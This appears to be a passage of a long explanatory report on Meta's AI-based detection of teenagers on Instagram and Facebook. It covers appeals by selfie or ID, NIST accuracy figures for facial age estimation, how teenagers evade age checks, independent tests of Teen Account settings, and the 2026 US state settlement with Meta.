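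The worldwide rollout adds languages on which the software has been trained less. One sign of a teenage blogger in the 2009 study by Argamon and colleagues was the missing apostrophe in "dont", which has no counterpart in Thai. A model has to learn what young people's writing looks like in each language. If it learns this badly, it will most likely ignore the text and miss teenagers. It could also mistake a regional way of writing for a youthful one and wrongly classify adults across a whole area as teenagers.

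School systems differ too. "Year 9" in Australia usually means a pupil of 13 to 15, but other countries number their school years differently. Where many children start school late or repeat a year, a secondary school pupil may be 19 or 20. Time spent offline is also harder to interpret where schools teach in two shifts, because half the pupils are free in the morning. A model trained mostly on Americans could make any of these mistakes, and Meta has not said how it adjusted the system for the countries it added in November.

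### What a useful test would include

To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how often it misses teenagers and how often it wrongly flags adults among accounts with adult birth dates, measured at the threshold Meta uses. They would also need to know what share of the people moved into Teen Accounts are adults. The results should cover each year of age separately, at least from 13 to 21, and each major country and language. Separate figures for new accounts and for people who rarely post would show whether the software works only on users who reveal a lot about themselves.

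The testers would have to sample both the accounts that the system moved, to find misplaced adults, and the accounts that it left alone, to find missed teenagers. In the hypothetical example with 100 million accounts, only about 5 in every 1,000 accounts left alone belong to teenagers, so a random sample of 1,000 would be far too small to compare countries or age groups. Even a sample of 20,000 would contain only about 107 missed teenagers.

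Finding out people's real ages is harder still. The testers can't rely on stated ages, or on birthday posts that the model may already use as a signal. If they ask users to volunteer an ID, teenagers who are hiding their age will probably decline. The testers could instead recruit families through schools, confirm the children's ages with their parents, and then ask the children in confidence which accounts they use. Some children would still hide an account. The testers should also report how many people refused to take part.

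In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a detailed evaluation of facial age estimation software. Performance varied with age, sex, country of birth and image quality. NIST could run many companies' software on the same photographs, but outsiders can't test Meta's behavioural system without the company's help because they would need access to Instagram accounts. The settlement provides for regular outside audits of Meta's age checks, which could give auditors that access, but the public would learn the error rates only if someone published the results.

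## What happens when a user disputes or evades the age check?

An adult wrongly placed in a Teen Account can usually get out by proving their age with a video selfie or a government ID. Someone whom Meta suspects of being under 13 has the same two options but loses access to the account in the meantime. The selfie is quick and doesn't require a document, but it works badly for people who have just turned 18, who are probably the adults Meta misplaces most often. Teenagers can also use the appeal to try to get back into adult settings, so making the appeal easier for adults tends to make it easier for teenagers too.

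### How an adult gets out of a Teen Account

The 34-year-old teacher whom the software mistook for a 15-year-old opens Instagram and finds that her profile is private and strangers can no longer message her. Ruchica S, in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, advises users to start with the notice in the app, if they received one, and then check the birth date on their account. The teacher's birth date is already correct, so she has to challenge the classification through the notice or Instagram's in-app support hub.

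Meta announced in 2025 that users wrongly placed in Teen Accounts could change their settings, but it did not say whether they would have to prove their age first. They probably do, because otherwise teenagers could change their settings as easily as misplaced adults. EFF wrote in a January 2026 guide that when Meta infers that someone is too young, it asks for a face scan or a photo ID.

If the teacher chooses the selfie, she films her face while turning her head in different directions. Instagram sends an image from the video to Yoti, whose software estimates her age. The result can take up to 20 minutes, and she can keep using the app while she waits. Instagram says that it and Yoti delete the image after the estimate. At 34, she should pass easily. But Instagram offers the selfie only in some countries, so adults elsewhere may have to use an ID.

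If the selfie makes her look too young, she can still send an ID. According to EFF, Meta passes the ID to Yoti and keeps its own copy for 30 days, while Yoti promises to delete its copy immediately after the check. Meta says on a help page for Meta Accounts, which people use with its Quest headsets, that a review may take up to 48 hours and that Yoti accepts passports and driver's licenses. Review times on Instagram may differ.

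Neither EFF's guide nor Instagram's selfie page describes a further appeal for someone whose ID fails. Meta's *Introducing New Ways to Verify Age on Instagram* (2022) describes a test of another option, "social vouching", in which other users confirmed a person's age. Meta's May 2026 post mentions only IDs and Yoti's selfie checks.

### When Meta suspects that the user is under 13

Meta did not say in its May post how long a suspected under-13 user has to prove their age before it deletes their deactivated account, but two reports about other deactivations and suspensions give a limit of 180 days.

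In South Korea, parents complained in November 2024 that Instagram had deactivated accounts showing their children. The Asia Business Daily's *Trying to Block Minors Backfires* quotes one parent whose account disappeared overnight without notice. Some parents suspected that AI had mistaken the account holders for children under 14 because of the photos. Meta reportedly emailed the owners that they could request a review within 180 days. The parents' explanation is plausible, but the article does not establish that AI made the decisions.

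The other report comes from AARP, a US organisation for older people, which helped a reader named Andrea with a suspended account. Meta's appeal process also required her to turn her face from side to side in front of a camera, although her case was not about age. Instagram rejected the appeal by email within minutes. AARP reports that users have 180 days to appeal a suspension and cannot get another review after that.

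TikTok can be stricter. EFF found that some of its users have as little as 23 days to contest an age decision.

| Step | Time | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a video selfie | Up to 20 minutes | Instagram's help page |
| Review of an ID | Up to 48 hours | Meta's help page for Meta Accounts |
| Deletion of the selfie image | After the estimate | Instagram's help page |
| Deletion of Meta's copy of an ID | After 30 days | EFF's guide |
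| Deletion of Yoti's copy of an ID | Immediately after the check | Yoti's promise, reported by EFF |
| Request for review of a deactivated or suspended account | Within 180 days | The Asia Business Daily and AARP |

A 13-year-old whom Meta mistakes for a 12-year-old may find it very hard to appeal. Few children of that age have a driver's license, and many have no passport. They also look much like 12-year-olds, so a selfie may not prove their age.

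In Australia, where the minimum age is 16, people who have just turned 16 face the same problem. According to eSafety's *Information from age-restricted platforms*, people aged 16 or older who are mistakenly locked out of Facebook, Instagram or Threads can send Yoti a selfie or a government ID.

### How software estimates age from a face

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know, much as Meta trains its own model on accounts. The software then uses the facial features associated with age in those photographs to estimate a new person's age as a number, such as 19.4.

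Researchers usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true ages. If the software estimates two 18-year-olds at 16 and 22, it is wrong by two and four years, so the mean absolute error is three years. This average counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although only an overestimate lets a teenager pass as an adult.

NIST runs the best-known independent tests of age-estimation software. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 versions of such software. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 years for the best software to 5.9 for the worst. Yoti's newest version in that update had an error of 3.3 years. Its error rose to 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken by border officers, probably in part because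 these pictures had lower contrast and more people had turned their heads.

Companies report better results from their own tests. Yoti (2025) puts its average error for ages 13 to 17 at 1.1 years. Matt Kaufman, chief safety officer of the gaming site Roblox, said in 2025 that its system could estimate ages between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years, according to Ortutay.

These figures do not necessarily contradict NIST's, because the age groups and photographs differ. NIST used stored pictures, whereas an app taking a live selfie can ask someone to move into better light and try again. NIST also did not test disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool the software.

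The software has also improved since that update. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest entries in May 2026. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported that Yoti had entered a newer version by January 2026. Instagram does not say on its help page which version it uses.

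### Why services set a buffer above the legal age

Facial age estimates can be off by two or three years, so a service that accepted every estimate of 18 or over would let many 17-year-olds through. Some services therefore accept a user only if their face looks several years older than the legal age, and ask everyone else for stronger proof. Shops do the same with alcohol when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID, even where the legal age is 18.

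The NIST results below show how such a buffer would affect people of different ages. NIST tested the Yoti version from the August 2025 update on immigration office photographs, and the figures are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

| True age | Passes if the face must look 25 or over | Passes if the face must look 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
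| 17 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 7.3% |

A threshold of 25 stops about 93% of 17-year-olds, but it also stops about 91% of 18-year-olds. If Meta misplaced equal numbers of people aged 18, 19 and 20, about 84% of them would fail a selfie check with this threshold and need an ID. The teacher would be much more likely to pass because she is well above 25.

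A service could choose a lower threshold. Yoti's own tests correctly estimated that 99.3% of people aged 13 to 17 were under 21, which suggests that a threshold of 21 would let few of them through. But about 7% of the 17-year-olds in NIST's photographs passed even at a threshold of 25. For behavioural estimates, some companies in the Australian trial used a buffer of half a year on either side of 18. That would be too narrow for estimates from faces, because even the best software in the NIST update was typically off by about two years.

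Instagram does not give its threshold on its help page, so we cannot tell whether a 19-year-old wrongly placed in a Teen Account could realistically leave it with a selfie or would usually still need the ID check.

### Differences by sex, region and skin tone

In the NIST update, the average error was generally higher for women than for men, and women's ages were more often overestimated. The Yoti version in the table classified 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over, compared with 0.8% of boys. With this software and threshold, a girl would be about seven times as likely as a boy to pass as an adult.

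Region of birth can matter even more. One product from the company Innovatrics judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over, but only 1.4% of those born in East Asia. Yoti's product had smaller differences in absolute terms. It passed about 4% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 0.6% of those born in Eastern Europe, though the margins of error were wide.

Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity and did not measure skin tone. Yoti has published its own results by skin tone. Its system correctly judged between 99.8% and 99.9% of people aged 13 to 17 to be under 25 in each of six groups. The results were consistent across groups in Yoti's test, but NIST's results for girls show that the system may be less accurate on other photographs.

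The newer results suggest progress. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that software from the company ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women in February 2026, the lowest of any entry. In the May 2026 update, the lowest reported rate of underage people passing a threshold of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

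When software overestimates the ages of a group, its teenagers pass the check more easily, as do its adults who were wrongly placed in Teen Accounts. Underestimates harm adults who appeal. In the May 2026 results, Entrust's software wrongly rejected 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. So a young man may sometimes have more trouble proving that he is an adult, although women's ages may be harder to estimate overall.

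### Who is worst placed to appeal

An 18-year-old with neither a passport nor a driver's license will find it especially hard to prove their age. They are likely to fail a selfie check with a large buffer, and they lack the documents that Yoti accepts. On a general help page about identity checks, Meta says it accepts documents such as student cards, library cards, refugee cards and loyalty cards. These may help someone recover an account, but many don't show a birth date, so they can't prove that someone is over 18.

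EFF warns that facial age estimation also works less well for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities. A disabled adult with an unusually young-looking face could fail the selfie check even at 30. They would lose time and privacy proving their age with an ID, and without one they could remain in a Teen Account for years.

How much waiting harms a user also depends on what they use Instagram for. A 19-year-old photographer whose customers send her messages could lose bookings as soon as her account becomes private and strangers can't contact her. She might lose one job during a two-day ID review. If Meta deactivates the account because it suspects she is under 13, customers can't find her page at all. People who sell children's clothes or run a school's account could face the same problem as the users in the South Korean cases, since they also post many pictures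 of children.

There is no public count of how many adults appeal and succeed. Such a count would understate how many adults are wrongly classified as teenagers, because some will accept the restrictions or open another account rather than send their face or ID to a company.

### How teenagers evade the checks

A teenager can evade an age check by having someone else take it, using an adult's account, or opening a new account. Ineqe, a safeguarding group, warns that a child could ask an older friend or sibling to appear in the selfie. It also warns that an adult could make a young person pose and then use the app themselves. That could help the adult pass as a teenager to contact teenagers. In both cases, Yoti's software may estimate the age of the face correctly while Meta applies the result to the wrong person.

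Some teenagers can pass the selfie check without trying to deceive the software. In the NIST results above, Yoti's software estimated that about one in fifteen 17-year-olds was at least 25. If each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old who tried five times would have about a 29% chance of passing at least once. The real increase would be smaller because the face is the same each time, but lighting and angle can still change the estimate. This is one reason the US settlement limits repeated attempts.

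Deliberate evasion is much harder to measure. The Australian regulator found that children often use a parent's account, but many of those parents may have agreed. Meta kept removing Australian accounts in the months after the under-16 law took effect. Some of these later accounts may have belonged to children who had come back, and others to children Meta had missed the first time.

Meta said in May that it was strengthening its measures to stop suspected under-13s from opening new accounts, but it did not say how many had tried. Even a good count would probably be too low, because it would miss the children who evaded detection.

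### What continuing inference adds

A check at sign-up examines a face or document only once, so it won't later detect a 15-year-old who passed with her sister's face. Meta's behavioural system can continue to assess her account after sign-up. Over the next few months, she may follow her classmates, write about her exams and receive a "happy 16th" from a friend, and each of these gives the software another chance to detect her.

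If a sign-up check stops 90% of the teenagers who try to register as adults, and continuing inference later finds 70% of the rest, the two together would miss only 3%. This assumes, probably too optimistically, that teenagers who pass the first check are no harder to find than others. A teenager careful enough to use someone else's face for the check may also avoid posting about school or birthdays.

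A teenager could also try to evade the check by abandoning a flagged account and opening another with an adult birth date. The software may then have to start again with almost no evidence. Meta could link the two accounts through a shared phone or friends in common, but it would need to collect and keep more information about its users.

Meta also has to decide what to do when later behaviour contradicts an age check a user has passed. If passing a selfie check protects an account permanently, a 15-year-old who used her sister's face will escape detection. If it doesn't, a 34-year-old teacher could prove her age and still be put back in a Teen Account the next time she posts about school. Meta could treat an ID as final but let later signals outweigh a selfie. That would catch more teenagers who used someone else's face, but adults without ID could be misclassified repeatedly. Meta did not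 explain in its May post which rule it follows.

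## What does a Teen Account change, and does it protect teenagers?

Teen Accounts filter content, limit how strangers can contact teenagers, and remind teenagers to close the app. Independent researchers have confirmed that some settings work, including the one that mutes notifications at night, but they found that many others were missing or easy to get round. Meta says that teenagers in these accounts see less sensitive content and have less unwanted contact, but it has published little of the data behind that claim. There is still no good evidence on whether Teen Accounts improve teenagers' wellbeing.

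### The settings that apply worldwide

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a critical report by the US children's advocacy group Fairplay, sets out what Meta promised for Instagram. A Teen Account is private by default, so the teenager has to accept each new follower, and only followers can see their posts. Only people the teenager follows or is already connected to can message, tag or mention them. A filter called Hidden Words is supposed to catch offensive language in comments and message requests.

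Meta lists similar defaults for Facebook and Messenger. Only friends can see a teenager's posts, and only friends and existing contacts can chat with them, although anyone who has their phone number can send a message request. Live broadcasting is off.

The 13+ content setting is meant to show teenagers content similar to material rated for ages 13 and over. It hides some posts, blocks search results for words such as "alcohol" and "gore", and limits contact with accounts that mainly share unsuitable content. Meta introduced it in four countries in October 2025 and announced a global expansion in June 2026. Parents can choose a stricter version called Limited Content. Meta is also testing a way to stop Instagram from showing teenagers one post after another about nutrition, weightlifting or anxiety, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands Teen Account protections across its platforms*.

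Teenagers get a notification to close the app after 60 minutes of use in a day, but they can ignore it. Sleep mode mutes notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. In the United States, Meta has agreed to a two-hour daily limit and a night-time block. Elsewhere, teenagers have a fixed limit only if a parent sets one.

A parent does this through supervision, an optional feature that links the parent's account to the teenager's. Supervising parents can block the app at certain hours and see whom their child has messaged on Instagram in the past seven days. On Facebook and Messenger, they can also see which topics their child has asked Meta's AI assistant about.

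The messaging limits mainly affect new contacts. Suppose a 15-year-old has spent two years on an adult account and follows 40 adults she has never met. Unless Meta removes those connections, the adults can still message her after the AI moves her into a Teen Account, because she follows them.

### Who can loosen the settings

Users aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to loosen any built-in protection. Those aged 16 and 17 can change most settings themselves. If supervision is on, however, they need a parent's approval unless the parent has let them manage their own settings. The 13+ content setting is an exception. When Meta introduced it in October 2025, it said nobody under 18 could leave the setting without a parent's permission.

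| Change | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17, without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Make an Instagram account public | Needs a parent's permission | Can do it alone |
| Loosen the limits on messages | Needs a parent's permission | Can do it alone |
| Turn off the 60-minute reminder or sleep mode | Needs a parent's permission | Can do it alone |
| Turn on live broadcasting on Facebook | Needs parental supervision | Can do it alone |
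| Leave the 13+ content setting | Needs a parent's permission | Needs a parent's permission |

A 17-year-old who registered as an adult and is moved into a Teen Account can therefore undo much of the change the same day. A 15-year-old can do the same if the AI mistakes her for 16.

It is also unclear whether every flagged account becomes private. According to Fairplay, Meta's private default covers new and existing accounts for users under 16, but only new accounts for those aged 16 and 17. The AI flags people who already have accounts, so a 17-year-old's account that has been public for years might stay public.

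### What Meta's retention figures measure

In April 2025, Meta reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the built-in restrictions since their launch, and that at least 54 million teenagers worldwide were in Teen Accounts, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In June 2026, the company said that nine in ten teenagers had stayed in the 13+ content setting, according to Mediaweek.

These figures measure the share of users who leave a setting on, not how often those users see harmful content or hear from strangers. A 14-year-old can't loosen the settings without a parent's permission, so the 97% includes teenagers who would have loosened them if they could. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds alone, who can change most settings themselves, would be better evidence of what teenagers want. The 97% also leaves out teenagers who avoided the restrictions by registering as adults.

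Meta has used a retention figure misleadingly before. In December 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, in a blog post. He wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. In August 2026, he admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed how few teenagers set them, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. He was testifying in a federal trial in California over claims that Meta had designed its apps to hook children, the same week Meta settled with the states.

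According to internal documents shown to the jury, the adoption rate was 1.8% for Take a Break reminders and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. At 1.8%, 18 in every 1,000 teenagers would turn on the reminders. If 90% of them kept the reminders on, Meta could report high retention for a tool that about 16 in 1,000 teenagers used.

The figures for Teen Accounts are better than that because the settings are on from the start. If 97% of younger teenagers keep them, nearly all younger teenagers in Teen Accounts have them. Former Meta data scientist George Volichenko testified that his team had wanted Take a Break to be on by default for younger teenagers, since people are much more likely to use a feature that is already on. He explained that the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram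 chief's frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

According to Michigan Public (2026), Mosseri testified that the point about low uptake became "entirely moot" when Meta turned the feature on by default for Teen Accounts in late 2024. A lawyer for Colorado replied that Meta had made the change only after the states sued it in 2023.

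Parents still have to turn supervision on. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2024 that "even when we build these controls, parents don't use them", according to Stuff, a South African technology site. In court, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of Teen Accounts with parental controls turned on.

### Do the settings function?

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reports the most detailed public test of Teen Accounts. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, first ran the test in March 2025 and repeated it in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the results that September with Fairplay and two groups that bereaved parents help lead, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS.

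The researchers tested 47 of the 53 safety announcements on a Meta web page, leaving out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. They set up test accounts on iPhones for a teenager, a supervising parent and someone trying to reach teenagers. They kept all the default settings on the teenage accounts and tested them when new and again after two weeks. For each tool, they acted out a realistic situation, such as an adult messaging a teenager who didn't follow them, and recorded the screen.

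They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if they could get around it in under three minutes. They rated it yellow if it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default, and green if it worked as Meta described.

| Kind of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
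| Time spent and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and sexualised content involving minors | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

The individual findings are more useful than the total of 30 red ratings (64% of all ratings), which doesn't measure how much of a Teen Account fails. Meta's page listed announcements going back years, and the researchers counted a discontinued tool the same as a current one that didn't work. The total also gives a minor feature as much weight as the block on messages from strangers.

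In March, an adult test account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, four years after Meta had promised to stop this. Meta had fixed the flaw by the second round of testing. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025) omits the fix and reports that adults could still send such messages. However, the researchers found that Instagram still recommended unknown adults for the teenager to follow, and that those adults could message the teenager once the teenager followed them. Instagram also encouraged the test teenagers to turn on disappearing messages, which users can't report once they have vanished.

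Hidden Words let through a message from one teenage account to another that called the recipient a "whore" and told her to kill herself. The search filters failed on small misspellings. When the researchers mistyped "I want to hurt myself", Meta's AI assistant identified the search as about self-harm, but the results still included accounts with self-harm content. After they marked videos of graphic injuries as "not interested", Instagram kept recommending similar ones.

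Daily Sabah reported that the researchers found no fault with two basic protections, Quiet Mode and the rule that parents must approve changes to a child's settings. A 14-year-old in a Teen Account is therefore likely to get fewer notifications at night and to need a parent's approval to change that.

The researchers concluded that Meta had dropped Take a Break, because they received no such prompts in March, June or July 2025 and found no way to turn the feature on. Mosseri, however, testified that it had been a default since late 2024. He may have been referring to the 60-minute reminder, which does a similar job, so the disagreement may be partly about names.

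Meta said that the report misrepresented its work, according to The Independent. The campaign groups have a stake in the result because they used it to call for new laws in the United States and the UK, though Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the section calling for them. Meta fixed the messaging flaw, which suggests that the researchers were right about at least one serious failure.

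A later audit by the university researchers compared Instagram with Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. OECD's *AI-Powered Child Safety Features on Social Media Platforms Fail to Protect Minors* (2026) lists the audit in June 2026. In an article for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers explained that they had checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They found that 51 of the 86 features (about 59%) were broken, buried in the settings or missing. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. The total covers four companies, so it can't show whether Instagram has improved since 2025, but it suggests that the problem is common across the industry.

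### Do they reduce harmful content and contact?

A filter with gaps can still reduce how much harmful content teenagers see. If it blocks nine in ten violent videos, a tester will soon find one that gets through, but teenagers are still better off than without the filter. Fairplay acknowledges that the 2025 test did not measure how often teenagers come across harmful content or talk to strangers.

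Meta spokesperson Liza Crenshaw told Alter that teenagers in these accounts saw sensitive material less often, had less unwanted contact and used Instagram less at night. These are the right things to measure, but Crenshaw did not say how large the reductions were or what Meta had compared the accounts with.

In June 2026, Meta cited an assessment by Alice, a digital safety company formerly called ActiveFence. Digital Watch reports that, according to Meta, Teen Accounts on the default 13+ setting showed 68% less mature content than a leading competitor's version for teenagers, and those on Limited Content showed 96% less.

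If both percentages use the same baseline, the default 13+ setting shows 32% as much mature content as the competitor and Limited Content shows 4%, so a teenager on the default would see eight times as much as one on the stricter setting. But the percentages are relative to the competitor and don't measure how much mature content teenagers see. If one in ten of the competitor's posts were mature, about one in 31 would be on the 13+ setting. If one in 1,000 were, the 13+ setting would have about one in 3,100.

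The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of moving a teenager from an adult account to a Teen Account, because Alice compared Instagram with another company's app. To measure that effect, Meta would have to compare Teen Accounts with adult accounts used by similar teenagers. Alice found weaknesses, including in how Meta detected accounts that regularly share unsuitable content, and Meta said it had updated its systems in response.

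Campaign groups using test accounts have come to much less favourable conclusions. In 2025, the US advocacy group Accountable Tech and the youth coalition Design It For Us tested the default protections for Accountable Tech's report *Scary Feeds*. Fairplay reports that Instagram recommended sexual content to every test account. This is strong evidence that the filter lets sexual content through, but it doesn't show how much, because an account that gets one sexual video in a week counts the same as one that gets fifty a day.

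The Molly Rose Foundation opened an Instagram account as a 15-year-old girl and judged that 97% of the recommended Reels (short videos) were likely to cause harm, particularly when seen in large numbers. One account can't represent all teenagers, because Instagram bases its recommendations partly on what a user has already watched. The result may be closer to the experience of a girl who has started watching videos about depression, and a filter matters most for users like her. Meta said it disagreed with the findings and called the method limited.

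Surveys can reach real teenagers, but their results depend on memory and honesty. In October 2025, Design It For Us and two US child advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a survey of 800 Instagram users aged 13 to 15. Nearly 60% reported unsafe content and unwanted messages in the previous six months, according to Alter. Of those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% believed some came from adults, and nearly 40% said the sender wanted a sexual or romantic relationship. Asked about reporting what they had seen, 56% said they hadn't because they were "used to it now".

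Meta called the survey report "deeply subjective" and said the groups that ran the survey misunderstood how the safety tools worked. The results suggest that unwanted contact is still common more than a year after Teen Accounts began. They can't show whether it has fallen, because the groups did not ask the same questions before the launch.

In an earlier survey of Meta's own, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). The survey dates from 2021, according to ChannelNews' *Court Documents Reveal Teen Exposure To Explicit Content On Instagram*, three years before Meta introduced Teen Accounts. This 19% can't be compared with the later 60%, because the newer survey covered more kinds of experience.

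Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his testimony about the 2021 results. Teenagers may forget what they saw or disagree about what counts as a sexual image. But if Meta repeated the question in the same way today, many of those errors would affect both results about equally, so the change between them would still be informative. Meta would also have to separate teenagers in Teen Accounts from those still registered as adults.

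### Does a Teen Account improve wellbeing?

Seeing less harmful content would probably help some teenagers. Fourteen-year-old Molly Russell, after whom the Molly Rose Foundation is named, engaged with more than 2,000 harmful posts on Instagram in the six months before her death in 2017. In 2022, a British coroner found that such content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. But her case alone can't show how much a typical teenager would benefit from a Teen Account.

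Meta's closest evidence is an internal study of parental controls in general, Project MYST, which suggested that time limits and content restrictions do little to reduce teenagers' compulsive use of social media. Lawyers presented it at a separate trial in Los Angeles in 2026, according to ContentGrip's *Meta’s internal study suggests parental controls don’t curb teen social media overuse*. The finding is a reason to doubt that supervision will solve overuse. It is less relevant to private profiles and message limits, which are mainly meant to keep strangers away.

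Some restrictions could also do harm. Instagram blocked the hashtag "#edrecovery", for example, because people used it to share eating disorder content, but a teenager trying to recover might have searched for it to find support. Whether the block helps overall depends on what teenagers find instead. When Fairplay's researchers typed only "#edrecov", Instagram suggested other hashtags that led to similar content.

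Meta could use its age detection system to study how Teen Accounts affect wellbeing. Users whose accounts score just above the threshold for a move should be much like those just below it, except that they have Teen Accounts. A few months after the move, Meta could ask both groups about their sleep, mood and unwanted messages. A difference between the groups would be better evidence of the accounts' effect than the share of teenagers who keep their settings, although it would apply mainly to users whose ages are hard to judge.

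### How experts reacted to the wider rollout

Nighat Dad, the founder of the Digital Rights Foundation, had asked Meta to extend its teen protections to the rest of the world before the company announced the November expansion. In *Meta Owes the Rest of the World Its Teen Protections*, Dad (2026) argues that the US settlement ended a long debate about whether strict defaults were feasible. She writes that campaigners outside the United States had heard for years that such defaults would break the product and that parental supervision and digital literacy were the answer. Dad sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, but wrote in a personal capacity.

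The November expansion met only part of her request. It brings more teenagers under the defaults that already apply worldwide, but does not give them the stricter time limits that Meta accepted in the United States.

Experts doubted whether the expansion would protect children from online harm, according to an Al Jazeera report in the Dominican Republic Post. Earlier criticism of Teen Accounts suggests a reason for their doubts. Béjar's team had already found faults in the accounts, and Sarah Gardner, who runs the Heat Initiative, told Alter in 2025 that they were "absolutely falling flat" on the safeguards Meta had promised.

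Others doubt that parents can make up for the gaps. Stuff points out that supervising parents see only general topics, such as "beauty", which could cover both make-up tips and videos promoting unrealistic bodies. To know which, they would have to watch the content and talk about it with their child. When Fairplay's researchers linked a parent's account to a test teenager's, Instagram gave the parent no sign that it had recommended violent and self-harm content to the teenager.

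Dad and the critics agree more than this suggests, since Béjar's team also wants protections that are on by default. They differ mainly in how much they trust the current ones. The benefit of the expansion depends on both how many teenagers the AI finds and how much the settings help them. Suppose the AI found 90% of the teenagers registered as adults. If Teen Accounts halved their unwanted messages, the total for the whole group would fall by 45%, assuming that the teenagers it missed had been receiving as many on average as those it found. If the settings cut messages by only 10%, the total would fall by 9%, and even perfect detection would raise that reduction only to 10%.

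## What does the US settlement require of Meta's age checks?

The settlement requires Meta to assess the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories by late August 2027. It limits the share of teenagers Meta may misclassify as adults, but sets no such limit for adults misclassified as teenagers.

### From lawsuit to judgment

Thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. They alleged that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its apps, employed features that encourage compulsive use by minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to defeat these claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits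 on teen social media use* (2026).

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes it as a test case in which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey sought roughly $200 billion in penalties.

Meta and the states settled in the second week. On 26 August they asked for a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to, and Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. It took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta denies the states' allegations, and the judgment is not an admission of liability. But the court can enforce the terms, so Meta can't abandon them as it could a company policy. Most of the terms last ten years.

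Only the participating governments can sue Meta for breaking the agreement. Individuals and schools can still sue over their own injuries, and EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of such lawsuits continue.

### Who signed, and how much Meta pays

Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out of the settlement. New Mexico had already won its own case. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reports that a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026 and that a judge added $567 million in August.

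Texas had not joined the federal case and made a separate deal worth $1.05 billion. The amount rises to $1.335 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept the same terms. The deal requires stricter age assurance and a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. ComplexDiscovery had not found the deal's text published by 29 August, so it is unclear whether Texas obtained accuracy ceilings or an auditor. Meta counts 52 attorneys general, not 51, because it includes Texas.

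News reports give several totals for the money, which cover different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | The most Meta could pay over the child-safety claims, as CNBC read the court filing |
| $17.1 billion | The same payments, plus about $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data |
| About $18 billion | Meta's total for its agreements with all 52 attorneys general, including Texas |

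PPC Land puts the maximum at $17.2 billion, which is probably the second total rounded up. Adding the basic Texas payment to that total gives a little over $18 billion, but ComplexDiscovery cautions that the published documents don't fully explain how the figures fit together.

All three totals are maximums. According to Meta (2026), it must pay about $12.7 billion over ten years regardless of what other companies do. The remaining $5.3 billion depends on what its rivals do.

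### Assessing every user within a year

Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to each user in the settling states within a year of the effective date. It can use its own methods or commercial ones, which another company develops and licenses. Yoti's selfie check would count as commercial, and the AI that looks for teenagers with adult birth dates would count as Meta's own. A tool that Meta builds or buys also counts as commercial if it works the same way as a commercial one, so Meta can't copy Yoti's software to get the looser accuracy limits that apply to its own methods.

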